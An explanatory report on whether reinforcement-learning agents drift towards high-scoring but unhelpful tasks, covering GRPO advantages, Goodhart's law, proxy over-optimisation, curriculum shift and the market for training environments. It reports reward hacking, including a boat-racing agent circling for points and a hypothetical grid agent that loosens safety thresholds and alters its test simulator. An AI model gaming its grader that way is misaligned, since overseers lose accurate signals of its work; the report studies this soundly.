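# Whether reinforcement-learning agents need human guidance to stay on useful tasks

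## How agents are trained on checkable tasks, and the argument that they drift

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task through a long series of actions, such as opening files, running commands or clicking through a website. It reads the result of each action, then acts again. Developers train agents largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task and receives a score, and an algorithm then adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. According to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (quoted in Willison, 2025), reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards became a standard major stage in building large models during 2025. A verifiable reward is a score that a program computes from an outcome it can check, such as whether code passes its tests.

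Such scores are easy to produce because nobody has to read the agent's work, but that also worries some researchers. They argue that without human guidance, training effort goes into parts of a task that score well but matter little to the target work, meaning the real projects people want the agent for, so people must keep guiding the training. Others expect better automatic methods to provide that guidance, or expect skill to spread from checkable tasks to everything else without guidance.

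### One round of training

Researchers call the model being trained the policy because it is formally a rule that assigns probabilities to possible actions. The policy acts inside an environment, such as a code repository or a copy of a website. In OpenEnv, an open-source framework for building environments, a client program starts an episode, submits the agent's actions to a server and receives the results, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026). In one such environment, Calendar Gym, the agent does scheduling tasks that require it to work out which calendar to use, what it has permission to change, and what to do first.

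In each round of training, the system draws a task from the task distribution, which is the set of training tasks and how often each one comes up. The policy makes several complete attempts at the task, called rollouts. A grader, which may be a test suite, a proof checker, another model or a person, scores each rollout. The algorithm then makes the actions in the better rollouts more likely and those in the worse rollouts less likely. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the update rule described below, used about 144,000 mathematics questions and sampled 64 answers to each.

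On a long task, a model may take thousands or even hundreds of thousands of steps before it produces a solution. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, it learns nothing until that solution is scored, and the single score then serves as the training signal for every step. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, explained this to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in a November 2025 interview, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*.

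### The group-relative update

A raw score of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure does not indicate whether the policy did better than usual. *DeepSeekMath* settled this by comparing each rollout with the others in its group, a method known as Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The adjusted score, called the advantage, is

advantage = (score − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose the policy makes 8 rollouts and 2 of them pass. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, about 0.433. A passing rollout gets 0.75 ÷ 0.433, or about +1.73, and a failing one gets −0.25 ÷ 0.433, or about −0.58. Some implementations compute the standard deviation by dividing by 7 instead of 8, which gives +1.62 and −0.54. *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention among the things that affect the estimate. Every token (a word or word fragment) that the model wrote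 in a rollout receives that rollout's value.

For pass-or-fail scores the two advantages depend only on the pass rate p. *CoVerRL* (2026) derives them as the square root of (1 − p)/p for a pass and minus the square root of p/(1 − p) for a failure. For groups of 8:

| Rollouts that pass | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
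| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

In the top and bottom rows, where the rollouts all pass or all fail, each score equals the mean, so all advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from the task. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the advantages in a group always sum to zero, and that the update gets smaller as the scores get closer together. Learning therefore concentrates on tasks that the policy solves only some of the time, regardless of how important those tasks are. For example, if the policy succeeds on 5% of its attempts at a valuable task, and the attempts are independent, about two in three groups of 8 will contain no success, and the compute used on them is wasted. With *DeepSeekMath*'s groups of 64, fewer than one group in twenty-five will contain no success.

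So training can weight even a well-chosen list of tasks towards those of middling difficulty. But this problem comes from the group-relative rule, not from reinforcement learning in general. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) fixes it without human intervention by replacing the group mean with a fixed reference, so that every pass counts +1 and every failure −1. A group in which every attempt fails then still pushes the policy away from those attempts, which on average raises the chance that at least one later attempt will succeed.

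*DeepSeekMath* also penalizes the policy for moving away from its starting point. It measures the distance by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over outputs sampled from the new policy, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each output is under the new policy than under the old. Two identical policies have a divergence of zero. If a policy drops half of its former outputs, counted by probability, and doubles the probability of the rest, the divergence is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. *DeepSeekMath* multiplies the divergence by 0.04 and subtracts the result from the training objective.

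Earlier systems used the same kind of penalty to limit over-optimisation, which means optimising a proxy (a measurable stand-in for a goal) until the real goal stops improving or gets worse. The penalty is the same whether a policy moves towards useful tasks or equally far towards useless ones. In the variant of *DeepSeekMath* that trains in repeated stages, each stage takes the current policy as its new starting point, so small movements can add up.

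### The argument that training drifts

Drift is the movement of training effort towards tasks or behaviour that score well but do not serve the target work. The case for expecting it, and for needing people to correct it, comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Training reinforces only what the grader scores.
2. Tasks that a program can grade cheaply are an unrepresentative slice of real work.
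3. Strong optimisation exploits the difference between the slice and the whole.
4. No number inside the loop gets worse when this happens.
5. So people must supply the correction.

The update rule largely supports the first premise, that training reinforces only what is scored. All correct answers in a group share one advantage, and *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) concludes that the method does not favor any particular way of spreading the policy's probability among them. Two software patches that both pass the tests get equal credit even if one leaves the code unmaintainable. Because one value covers a whole rollout, a successful attempt also reinforces its pointless detours, but habits that are equally common in passes and failures roughly cancel out over many rollouts. The premise implies that training neglects unscored qualities. Whether those qualities also get worse depends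 on whether they compete with the scored ones for the same limited effort.

Gradable tasks may be unrepresentative because not every task can be practised in this way. In another passage quoted by Willison (2025), Karpathy said that the agent must be able to start again from the beginning, make a great many attempts, and get an automatic reward for each. Fixing a bug in a repository with good tests meets all three conditions, but raising money from investors meets none of them. As Reed (2026) puts it in *The Goodhart Singularity*, "There is no Github for closing a Series B". GitHub is the site where programmers keep code and a record of their changes to it. Reed argues that for most tasks in the economy, the available text describes or discusses the work but does not record anyone doing it.

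Even when a task can be graded, a neatly specified version can be much easier than the one people face at work. Turing, which built Calendar Gym, reported that agents succeeded about 90% of the time when the task named the calendars by their identifiers and about 40% when it described them in ordinary language. Turing was testing agents, not training them, so the result doesn't show whether practice on the first version would help with the second. It does show that a score can depend heavily on details a task writer might choose for convenience.

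The standard illustration of the third premise comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), in which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described an agent they had trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would say the aim is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the others. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, and the researchers assumed that points would reflect progress. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass for when they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the course, yet its average score was 20% higher than that of human players.

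The researchers could not detect the problem from the score and had to look at what the boat was doing. This is a small example of the fourth premise, and the problem is made worse by how little information the training signal carries. The Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that the shift from pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, to reinforcement learning cut the information available per hour of training by a factor of between 1,000 and 1,000,000. A pass mark gives very little information about why an attempt passed, and none about whether the task was worth doing. *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in the language-model newsletter Interconnects, points to a long-standing gap between models that score higher on accuracy and models that users find more productive.

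The most direct opposition to the argument comes from *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), which discusses a comment by Cindy Wu. Wu objected that somebody has to define a metric before it can be climbed, and that turning vague goals into measures that resist gaming is most of the work. Patel answered that good automatic measures of general ability exist, such as a model's error in predicting text held back from its training and the speed at which it masters a video game it has never seen. Developers can compute such measures without asking anyone for an opinion. If the measures track real usefulness, the fourth premise holds for the training loop alone but fails for the loop combined with a set of separate tests.

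That reply exposes a gap between the premises and the conclusion. If no signal inside the loop registers the loss, the correction has to come from outside the loop, but not necessarily from people. Reed fills the gap by claiming that information about what customers want does not exist until they act, so no simulation can contain it. This claim is much stronger than the four premises, and Reed applies it to most work other than coding, the field where agents now train most intensively.

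The argument that agents drift also assumes that training on checkable tasks does little for other tasks. *DeepSeekMath* offers a small piece of evidence against that. Its reinforcement learning used only questions related to two English-language benchmarks, yet accuracy on CMATH, a Chinese one, rose from 84.6% to 88.8%. Both the training and the test were in mathematics, however, and opinion is split on how well training carries over to less similar tasks. In *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032*, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt told a doubtful Patel that he expected training on small checkable tasks to carry over fairly well to AI research. Patel had largely come to agree by November 2026, while granting in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI's progress in mathematics leans towards the parts that are easy to verify.

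### A student who only practises for contests

Sutskever's own example, from the 2025 interview, doesn't involve a broken scoring rule. One student decides to become the best competitive programmer, practises for 10,000 hours, solves every available problem and memorises the techniques. Another practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel thought the second student would have the better career, and Sutskever agreed. Sutskever said today's models are like the first student, only more so, because developers collect every existing contest problem and then generate variations.

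The boat and the contest student need different remedies. The boat is a case of reward hacking, because it got a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. The student solves the contest problems honestly and well, but contests are a small part of a programmer's job. An inspector who watches one rollout can catch a reward hack, and a better grader can often prevent it. Drift can't be seen in any single rollout, since each one is a real solution to a real problem. To detect it, a person or a program has to compare the distribution of training tasks with the work the agent is meant to do.

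Sutskever offered the analogy as an intuition, without measurements, but gave a more specific explanation for it. In pre-training, developers use all the text they can get, but in reinforcement learning they have to choose what to train on. Sutskever had heard that every company has teams that only produce new environments, and suspected that these teams take inspiration from the public evaluations they want the next model to do well on. Patel concluded that "the real reward hacking is the human researchers". If Sutskever's suspicion is right, people have helped cause drift by basing training on the tests that ought to reveal it. Whether more human involvement in picking tasks would help therefore depends on what those people are trying to achieve.

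Patel thought developers could solve this problem either by widening the range of environments to cover judgement and taste as well as contests, or by finding a method that lets an agent trained in one environment improve in others. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, later told Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, that if both approaches failed, AI would be extremely good at whatever people put into a benchmark or an environment, but a lasting gap would remain between its performance there and in the world. Millidge thought this unlikely because reinforcement learning already produces some generalisation.

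### What people can supply, and three meanings of "needed"

People can guide training in several ways. They can choose the tasks and how often each comes up, write the graders, supply behaviour for the policy to imitate, or rate what the policy produces. A system may need one of these and not the others, and each has an automated alternative. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025) recounts that models now create training data, set themselves challenges and evaluate their own performance, and that synthetic data and language-model judges have become ordinary parts of building leading systems.

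Much of the disagreement is about what "needed" means. In the strongest sense, it means that no automatic method, however good, could ever keep agents useful without human guidance. Reed's claim about markets is this strong, so one automatic method that did keep them useful would refute it for the work in question.

A weaker claim is that human guidance is easier in practice than the automatic alternatives. The boat-racing agent that circled instead of finishing is a good example, because OpenAI thought a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the circling. The same post also proposed training the agent on many similar games so that it could infer that the goal of a race is to finish. But this requires many games, and the agent can infer the wrong thing. For example, an agent trained on racing games with a small penalty for leaving the road may learn to treat leaving the road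 as a minor mistake even where the stakes are higher.

Some guidance is needed only once, while some must continue as the agent learns. Somebody could fix CoastRunners in an afternoon by rewarding progress along the course, and the fix would last. A grader for open-ended work may need repeated correction. *DeepSeekMath* notes that as the policy improves, an old reward model, the trained model that scores its answers, may no longer be good enough to supervise it. The correction had to be continuous, and a program carried it out by training the reward model on the policy's latest outputs, mixed with 10% of older data.

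## Why optimising part of a goal can damage the rest

Optimising a score can worsen the qualities it leaves out when they compete with the scored ones for limited effort. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows when this must happen.

In their model, a person values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but limited resources make it impossible to have unlimited amounts of them all. The person gives a robot a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as the limit allows. If this process settles, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level, because any resources still going to it could have gone to a rewarded one.

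That may be tolerable if the omitted attributes cannot fall low enough to do harm. Under the main theorem, for any level of value, however low, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually takes the world below that level if two conditions hold. First, a world changed far enough in any direction must be impossible or undesirable (formally, the set of feasible states above any given level of value must be compact). Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

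Diminishing returns are the usual reason the compactness condition holds. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the value gained from it per unit of resource. The condition holds if sensitivity shrinks towards zero as an attribute grows, provided that value and resource use each add up across attributes and the resources needed for an extra unit never fall close to zero. They illustrate this with a content recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. With every pair of these they tried as the proxy, total value ended lower than it started.

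### Ten units of effort

Suppose a coding agent divides ten units of effort between passing tests (x) and keeping the code maintainable (y). The true value of its work is √x + √y, so both kinds of effort have diminishing returns. Training starts at x = 2 and rewards only x.

| Effort on tests (x) | Effort on maintainability (y) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
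| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

At first, optimising the proxy raises the true value, because at x = 2 a little more effort on tests adds twice as much value as the same effort on maintainability. Past x = 5, each further shift towards tests lowers the value, and by x = 10 it is about a quarter lower than at the start. The loss stops there because y cannot go below zero. The unlimited losses in the theorem can occur only when something can keep getting worse, such as a company's debts.

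Suppose a reviewer looks at the code when x = 8, finds it hard to maintain, and switches the reward to y alone. Effort shifts back towards y and the value rises to 4.47 again, but without a second intervention the shift continues past this peak and the value falls to 3.16 at x = 0. A reviewer who checks after every unit of movement, and rewards whichever quality would then add more value, keeps the value between 4.45 and 4.47. But a reviewer who replaces the proxy with √x + √y needs to intervene only once. How often people must intervene therefore depends on how much information each correction gives the training process.

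Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies, one of which is repeated updating. At each check, the person rewards the attributes that then have the highest sensitivity. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that value keeps rising until the sensitivities even out, as long as the robot wastes no resources and changes the world only a little between checks. If the robot may waste resources, the best guarantee comes from switching it off immediately, which gains nothing.

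The other remedy is to forbid the agent from changing the omitted attributes. In the coding example, this would hold y at 8, and since all ten units of effort are in use, x would stay at 2. The rule prevents harm but allows progress only if the agent has spare effort.

The model also holds the resource limit fixed, whereas training usually makes an agent more capable. With enough extra resources, an agent can neglect maintainability entirely and still be more useful than before. If it had twenty units and used them all on tests, its value would rise from the original 4.24 to 4.47, although an even split would give 6.32.

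*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) proves a version of the theorem for AI agents. Its agent responds partly to its evaluation and partly to what its designers want. If the two count equally in the coding example, the agent settles at x = 8 and y = 2. Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking is a structural equilibrium rather than a correctable bug. Their proof shows that the agent falls short of the ideal split of effort, but it does not show that training makes the agent worse than it was before.

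They also argue that the problem grows with the number of tools an agent can use, because each pair of tools that interact adds a way for the work to go wrong. If every pair interacts, 10 tools give at least 55 qualities to check, and 100 tools give at least 5,050. Unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the number of pairs, the share of qualities checked tends to zero. This assumes that each quality needs its own check, but one end-to-end test, such as whether a customer can complete a purchase, can detect failures in many of them at once.

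### How far to push a proxy

The rise and fall in the example is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and usually worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this curve for language models. Because collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model instead. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models on most of those labels. They then optimised answers against the proxies and tracked the gold model's scores.

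They write d for the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. The gain in gold score, R, followed one formula for reinforcement learning and another for best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one that the proxy rates highest:

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

Here α reflects how fast the gold score improves at first, and β how fast over-optimisation reduces that improvement. Under the best-of-n formula, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from results with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results with n up to 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences without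 a separate reward model.

Larger proxy reward models and more training data raised the gold score, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance from the original policy. It had the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

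Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far is safe for a given amount of data. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

More optimisation helps until K reaches about log M. Beyond that, it risks over-optimising the proxy. When data limits the gain, doubling it requires raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion. The formula fitted experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons well, but a plain logarithm fitted some of them about equally well. The experiments selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model and did not train a policy by reinforcement learning.

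Random error in a proxy doesn't by itself explain why true value falls. Gao and colleagues show that if true quality and the proxy's error are independent and normally distributed, choosing higher-scoring answers always improves expected quality. With equal variances, half of any gain in score is, on average, a gain in true quality. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), the result depends on how common extreme values are. When extreme errors are much more common than extreme quality, the top-scoring answers are increasingly those with the largest errors, and further selection lowers true quality. A grader's rare but very large mistakes can therefore matter more than its average accuracy.

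### When to stop

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) looked for the same curve in small simulated worlds, such as grids and branching trees, with randomly generated true and proxy rewards. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments, so over-optimisation was common but far from universal. However, results from random rewards in toy worlds are only weak evidence of the rate for coding agents.

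One explanation for this damage is geometric. A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps given less weight. The possible policies then form a solid with flat faces, and each reward points in a fixed direction through it. If the angle between the proxy (the reward used in training) and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, training that starts inside the solid at first raises both. When training reaches a face, it can only move along that face in a direction that still raises the proxy, and that direction may lower the true reward. The true reward can fall in this way even without diminishing returns.

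The geometry gives a rule for when to stop training. Let θ be the largest plausible angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training should stop when the proxy's gain per unit of change in behaviour drops below sin θ times its maximum rate. For θ = 30 degrees, the threshold is half the maximum rate. The rule prevented every fall in true reward in the experiments, but it is cautious, and following it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

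This qualifies the claim that no number inside the training loop gives a warning. Slowing gains on the proxy give one, but only to somebody who knows θ, and the guarantee fails if the chosen θ is too small. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from expert judgement or from the amount of data behind the proxy.

### Catastrophic proxies and harmless errors

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), a recent theoretical paper, is much more pessimistic. It considers a very capable agent whose designers fix its goal in advance and base that goal only on outcomes. In its hypothetical example, a coding agent runs an energy grid and earns reward for reducing outages and passing simulation tests. The agent reduces outages by loosening the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, and passes the tests by altering the simulator.

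Designers can patch any such failure once they know about it, but Marklund and colleagues prove that ruling out failures in advance requires a minimum amount of information about true preferences. This minimum grows with the information needed to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of alternatives the agent needs in case that outcome is unattainable. For the grid, they suggest it could reach millions or billions of terabytes. The estimate depends on the strong assumption that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any others, or only about a fixed group of similar ones. They also prove that, given a suitable proxy and limited optimisation, an agent needs very little information to do better than an uninformed one.

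*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves that however small an error is allowed in a proxy, some proxy within that limit is catastrophic. The proof does not cover how likely training is to produce such a proxy, and the one it constructs is not a natural choice. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a more recognisable example, in which a small reward for reaching a stepping stone lets an agent earn more reward by staying there than by continuing to the goal, because continuing involves a long stretch with little reward. The boat in CoastRunners similarly circled to collect points instead of finishing the race.

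Other scoring errors do little harm, and some even help. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove, for a simplified policy with a single prompt, that giving an output the wrong score has almost no effect if the policy hardly ever produces it. Scoring a mediocre output too low can even speed up learning, because rewarding it may keep the policy near it for an arbitrarily long time. They also show that partial credit can hinder training when the starting policy produces partly correct answers much more often than fully correct ones. The damage from a faulty grader therefore depends on the policy being trained as well as the size of the errors.

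### A skewed mix of tasks

Even with a perfect grader, training can prepare an agent poorly for its target work if tasks come up in the wrong proportions. In *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in automatic curricula, programs that choose training tasks by how much the agent stands to learn from them. They call the resulting mismatch between training and real use "curriculum-induced covariate shift".

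A mismatch between how often tasks appear in training and in real use is often harmless. If an agent can tell from its observations which task it faces, the best action is the same however often that task comes up. An agent that can see it is working in Python loses nothing in principle if most of its training was in Java. But this holds only if training includes every kind of real task at least occasionally, and agents cannot practise some work, such as fundraising, at all.

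When a task is ambiguous, a curriculum can teach an agent the wrong choice. In one experiment by Jiang and colleagues, an agent crosses several rooms and then has to eat either an apple or a banana, with no clue as to which is correct. In real use, the apple is correct 70% of the time and gives a reward of 3, while the banana gives 10 when it is correct. Always choosing the apple therefore gives an average reward of 0.7 × 3 = 2.1, and always choosing the banana gives 0.3 × 10 = 3. But if a curriculum makes the apple correct in more than about 77% of training episodes, the apple gives the higher average reward during training, and an agent that learns to choose it gets 30% less reward in real use. More training on the same mix won't help, because the agent is already making the best choice for that mix.

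A coding agent faces similar ambiguity when it cannot tell from a request whether the code is a throwaway script or part of a product that a team will maintain for years. If most of its training tasks ended as soon as the tests passed, its best guess will be to write code suited to a throwaway script.

In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues trained agents to drive on tracks that could contain invisible black ice. The curriculum favoured ice-free tracks because they were easier to drive and earned higher returns, and its measure of learning potential grew with returns. The researchers had worried about the opposite problem, that it would show too much ice and make the drivers timid. The shift towards ice-free tracks is a small example of drift, caused by an automatic rule for choosing tasks. If a model also writes the tasks, the mix can narrow in more ways.

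Their correction was also automatic. The curriculum could still choose difficult tracks, but the agent learned from simulated next steps in which ice was as likely as it would be in reality, given what the agent had already experienced. With ice on about 40% of the track, the corrected agent scored 195, against 43 with the ordinary curriculum and 95 with randomly drawn tracks. Under realistic conditions, where ice was rare, it scored 616, against 543 with the ordinary curriculum and 581 with randomly drawn tracks.

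The proof behind this method assumes that an agent can choose the best action for each situation separately. A network with limited capacity or training time may have to trade one skill against another. Suppose it has ten units of capacity to divide between puzzles and maintenance work, its skill at each is the square root of its share, and real work contains equal amounts of both. If 90% of its training is on puzzles, it puts 9.88 units into them and is 22% less useful than it would be with an even split. If 60% is on puzzles, it is only 2% less useful. Both losses would be smaller if practice on one kind of task also improved the other, which this example assumes it doesn't.

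### Where corrections can come from

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the party that updates the proxy "the human", but their proof requires only that this party know which attributes matter most at each moment, so a program with the same knowledge would do equally well. Jiang and colleagues need the real frequency of each condition, which developers can often estimate from records. In the experiments by Aouad and colleagues, a model with 70 billion parameters supplied all the comparisons.

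A correction needs information that the proxy lacks. Running the same test suite more often adds no new information, and a second grader trained on the same labels is likely to share many of the first one's mistakes. To check maintainability, developers could measure how long a different agent takes to add a feature to the finished code. A person would have to decide that ease of change matters, but would not have to judge each rollout. Once training rewards this measure, it becomes another proxy that an agent can over-optimise.

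Human judgement has the same weakness. Wang and Huang count human ratings among the finite evaluations their theorem covers, and a reviewer who spends ten minutes on a patch will overlook some of its qualities. People may be better at noticing a problem that nobody thought to list, but the theorems don't show whether they are, because Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume a human who already knows the true value of every attribute.

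Information about preferences has to come from people initially, but they need not keep supplying it manually. Marklund and colleagues suggest that an agent could receive feedback as it works, ask about outcomes it is unsure of, or learn from its environment what its designers want. They leave open when such updating would prevent catastrophe. Asking at the right moment might also mean that much less data is needed. The slow logarithmic growth found by Aouad and colleagues applies to comparisons chosen in advance, and they leave for future work the case in which each question depends on earlier answers.

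## How people choose the training tasks, and what difference the choice makes

Developers can build knowledge of useful work into training by choosing the tasks, and an industry now supplies them. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in this industry for the research group Epoch AI in early 2026, some at startups that build environments and others at companies that train models. Mathematics and coding tasks came first because their answers are easy to check. The interviewees saw growing demand for office tasks, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records.

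### How a task reaches a training run

A task consists of a prompt, which gives the agent an objective, and a grader. In a copy of Excel, for example, the objective might be to make a pivot table of revenue by region, and the grader would compare the agent's table with a reference solution. One copy of Excel can hold hundreds of tasks, but a coding environment often has only one, because setting up another repository takes little work.

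AI companies build some training environments themselves and buy others. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, counted more than 35 startups that sell them, most with fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. One of the startups, Bespoke Labs, simulates whole firms, including their codebases, support tickets, email and chat threads (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*).

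Writing the tasks and building the simulated software they run in are often separate jobs. Mercor, a company that hires out experts to AI developers, has a network of more than 5 million people who write tasks and the programs that check them. In July 2026 it bought Deeptune, which builds the simulated software (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*).

In coding, programs do much of the selection. Kourabi and Patel describe the pipeline behind SWE-rebench, a public collection of tasks, and expect AI companies to use something similar. The pipeline starts with about 450,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) from GitHub and keeps the accepted ones that come with a clear description of the problem and add or change tests. A language model then writes installation instructions, and a program runs the tests before and after the original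 fix. The pipeline keeps a task only if at least one test fails before the fix, every failing test passes afterwards, and nothing else breaks.

Fewer than 5% of the pull requests, 21,336 in all, become training tasks. These come from projects with good tests and well-described problems. A vague complaint about badly tested code has almost no chance of being included. Such work is excluded because a program cannot grade it, not because anyone decided it was unimportant.

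### Prices and quality control

Several interviewees said a task costs $200 to $2,000, with a few complex software tasks reaching $20,000. A copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned a price of about $300,000 for a good copy of a product like Slack. A buyer who wants exclusive use pays four or five times as much.

Training an agent on a task can cost more than buying the task. Mechanize, a company that sells software-engineering tasks, estimates that developers spend about $2,400 of compute on each one. Its founders, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), argue in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* that if developers buy more tasks on a fixed budget, each task is less informative and covers less of the work.

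Suppose a $200 task and a $2,000 task would be equally valuable if they worked, and each needs $2,400 of compute. The totals are $2,600 and $4,400, so the cheap task is the better buy only if it is more than 59% as likely to work as the expensive one. Mechanize has an obvious interest in this conclusion. The conclusion is also weaker if a developer first tests each task with a few rollouts and drops those that don't work before spending the full $2,400.

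Newer prices are for recorded work, which developers can turn into tasks or train a model to imitate. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, quotes 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for one record of a user's behaviour and about 10,000 yuan ($1,500) for a record of a complete piece of work.

Spending on human experts has also grown. Mercor raised $750 million in November 2026 (Riley, 2026, *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*). It took in $614 million in the first half of the year, about 91% of it from developers of AI models, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to its experts, or roughly $400 million over those six months. Some of that money paid for rating models' answers rather than for work on tasks, but the spending shows that automatic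 scoring has not removed people from the process.

Quality control is harder than finding the experts. Barber and Denain's interviewees described contractors who might be using language models to do the work, and website copies that were too buggy to be useful. Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) reports a worse case, in which a chain of subcontractors passed down a 5-million-yuan order until each item paid 1.5 to 3 yuan. The subcontractors did the first 5% carefully and padded the rest.

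Buyers now test suppliers with ablations, in which they train a model with and without a supplier's data and compare the results. This check is automatic, but its result depends on the test used. According to Huxiu, some data companies publish benchmarks and also sell training packs drawn from the same source. Such a pack could do well in an ablation scored on that benchmark without making the model more useful. This lends some support to Sutskever's suspicion that people model training tasks on evaluations. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees thought the best task writers were probably "the people who create benchmarks that actually get used".

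### Setting the difficulty

Several interviewees wanted the policy to solve a new task at least 2% or 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 rollouts. If no rollout succeeds, the task may be impossible. A second person can rule that out by solving the task without seeing the answer. One interviewee suggested starting with a mix in which the policy solves some tasks 30% of the time, others 5% of the time and others never. As the policy improves on the easier tasks, some of the hardest become learnable. The same interviewee suggested discarding tasks once their pass rate reaches about 70%.

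Zhang (2026), in *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*, recommends choosing tasks by how much the current policy can learn from them, rather than choosing the hardest tasks that anyone can solve. Zhang gives the usual reason, which is based on the variance of the reward. For a pass-or-fail score, this variance is p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate. It is 0.25 when the policy passes half the time, about 0.02 when it passes 2% of the time, and zero when it always passes or always fails. In one project that Zhang cites, difficulty ratings predicted whether a model would solve a task but not how much the task helped in training.

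A middling pass rate can also indicate a broken environment. The Agentic AI Foundation describes a project that trained a model to paint in watercolour by writing code. When the rendering program timed out, the system gave the painting a score of zero. Suppose a policy always does a task correctly but 30% of its rollouts time out. The measured pass rate is then 70%, and about 94% of groups of 8 rollouts contain both passes and failures, so training keeps updating the policy on noise. The project's developer fixed the problem by excluding the timed-out rollouts from each group.

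### Two pools of tasks

None of these rules depends on whether a task is useful. To see how that can skew training, take 500 tasks from the target work, each of which the policy solves 2% of the time, and 500 irrelevant puzzles, each of which it solves half the time. Under GRPO, a group of rollouts teaches the policy something only if it contains both passes and failures. For a group of n rollouts, the probability of this is

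1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

With groups of 8, that is 14.9% for a relevant task and 99.2% for a puzzle. If the policy tries every task once, using one group each time, the expected results are:

| Rollouts per group | Relevant tasks with mixed results | Puzzles with mixed results | Relevant share of mixed groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 75 of 500 | 496 of 500 | 13% |
| 16 | 138 of 500 | 500 of 500 | 22% |
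| 64 | 363 of 500 | 500 of 500 | 42% |

Half of the tasks are relevant, but with groups of 8 they supply only 13% of the groups from which the policy learns. GRPO gives a lone pass a much larger advantage than a pass in an evenly split group, but the other 425 relevant groups contain no passes, so the policy learns nothing from them.

Filtering can make the imbalance worse. A developer who keeps only tasks with at least one success in 64 trial rollouts will lose about 137 of the relevant tasks by chance and almost none of the puzzles.

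Retiring tasks at a 70% pass rate helps, because the puzzles leave the pool as the policy learns to solve them. The benefit lasts only if better tasks replace them. Puzzles are easy to produce, so a developer who chooses new tasks by pass rate alone will keep adding more puzzles.

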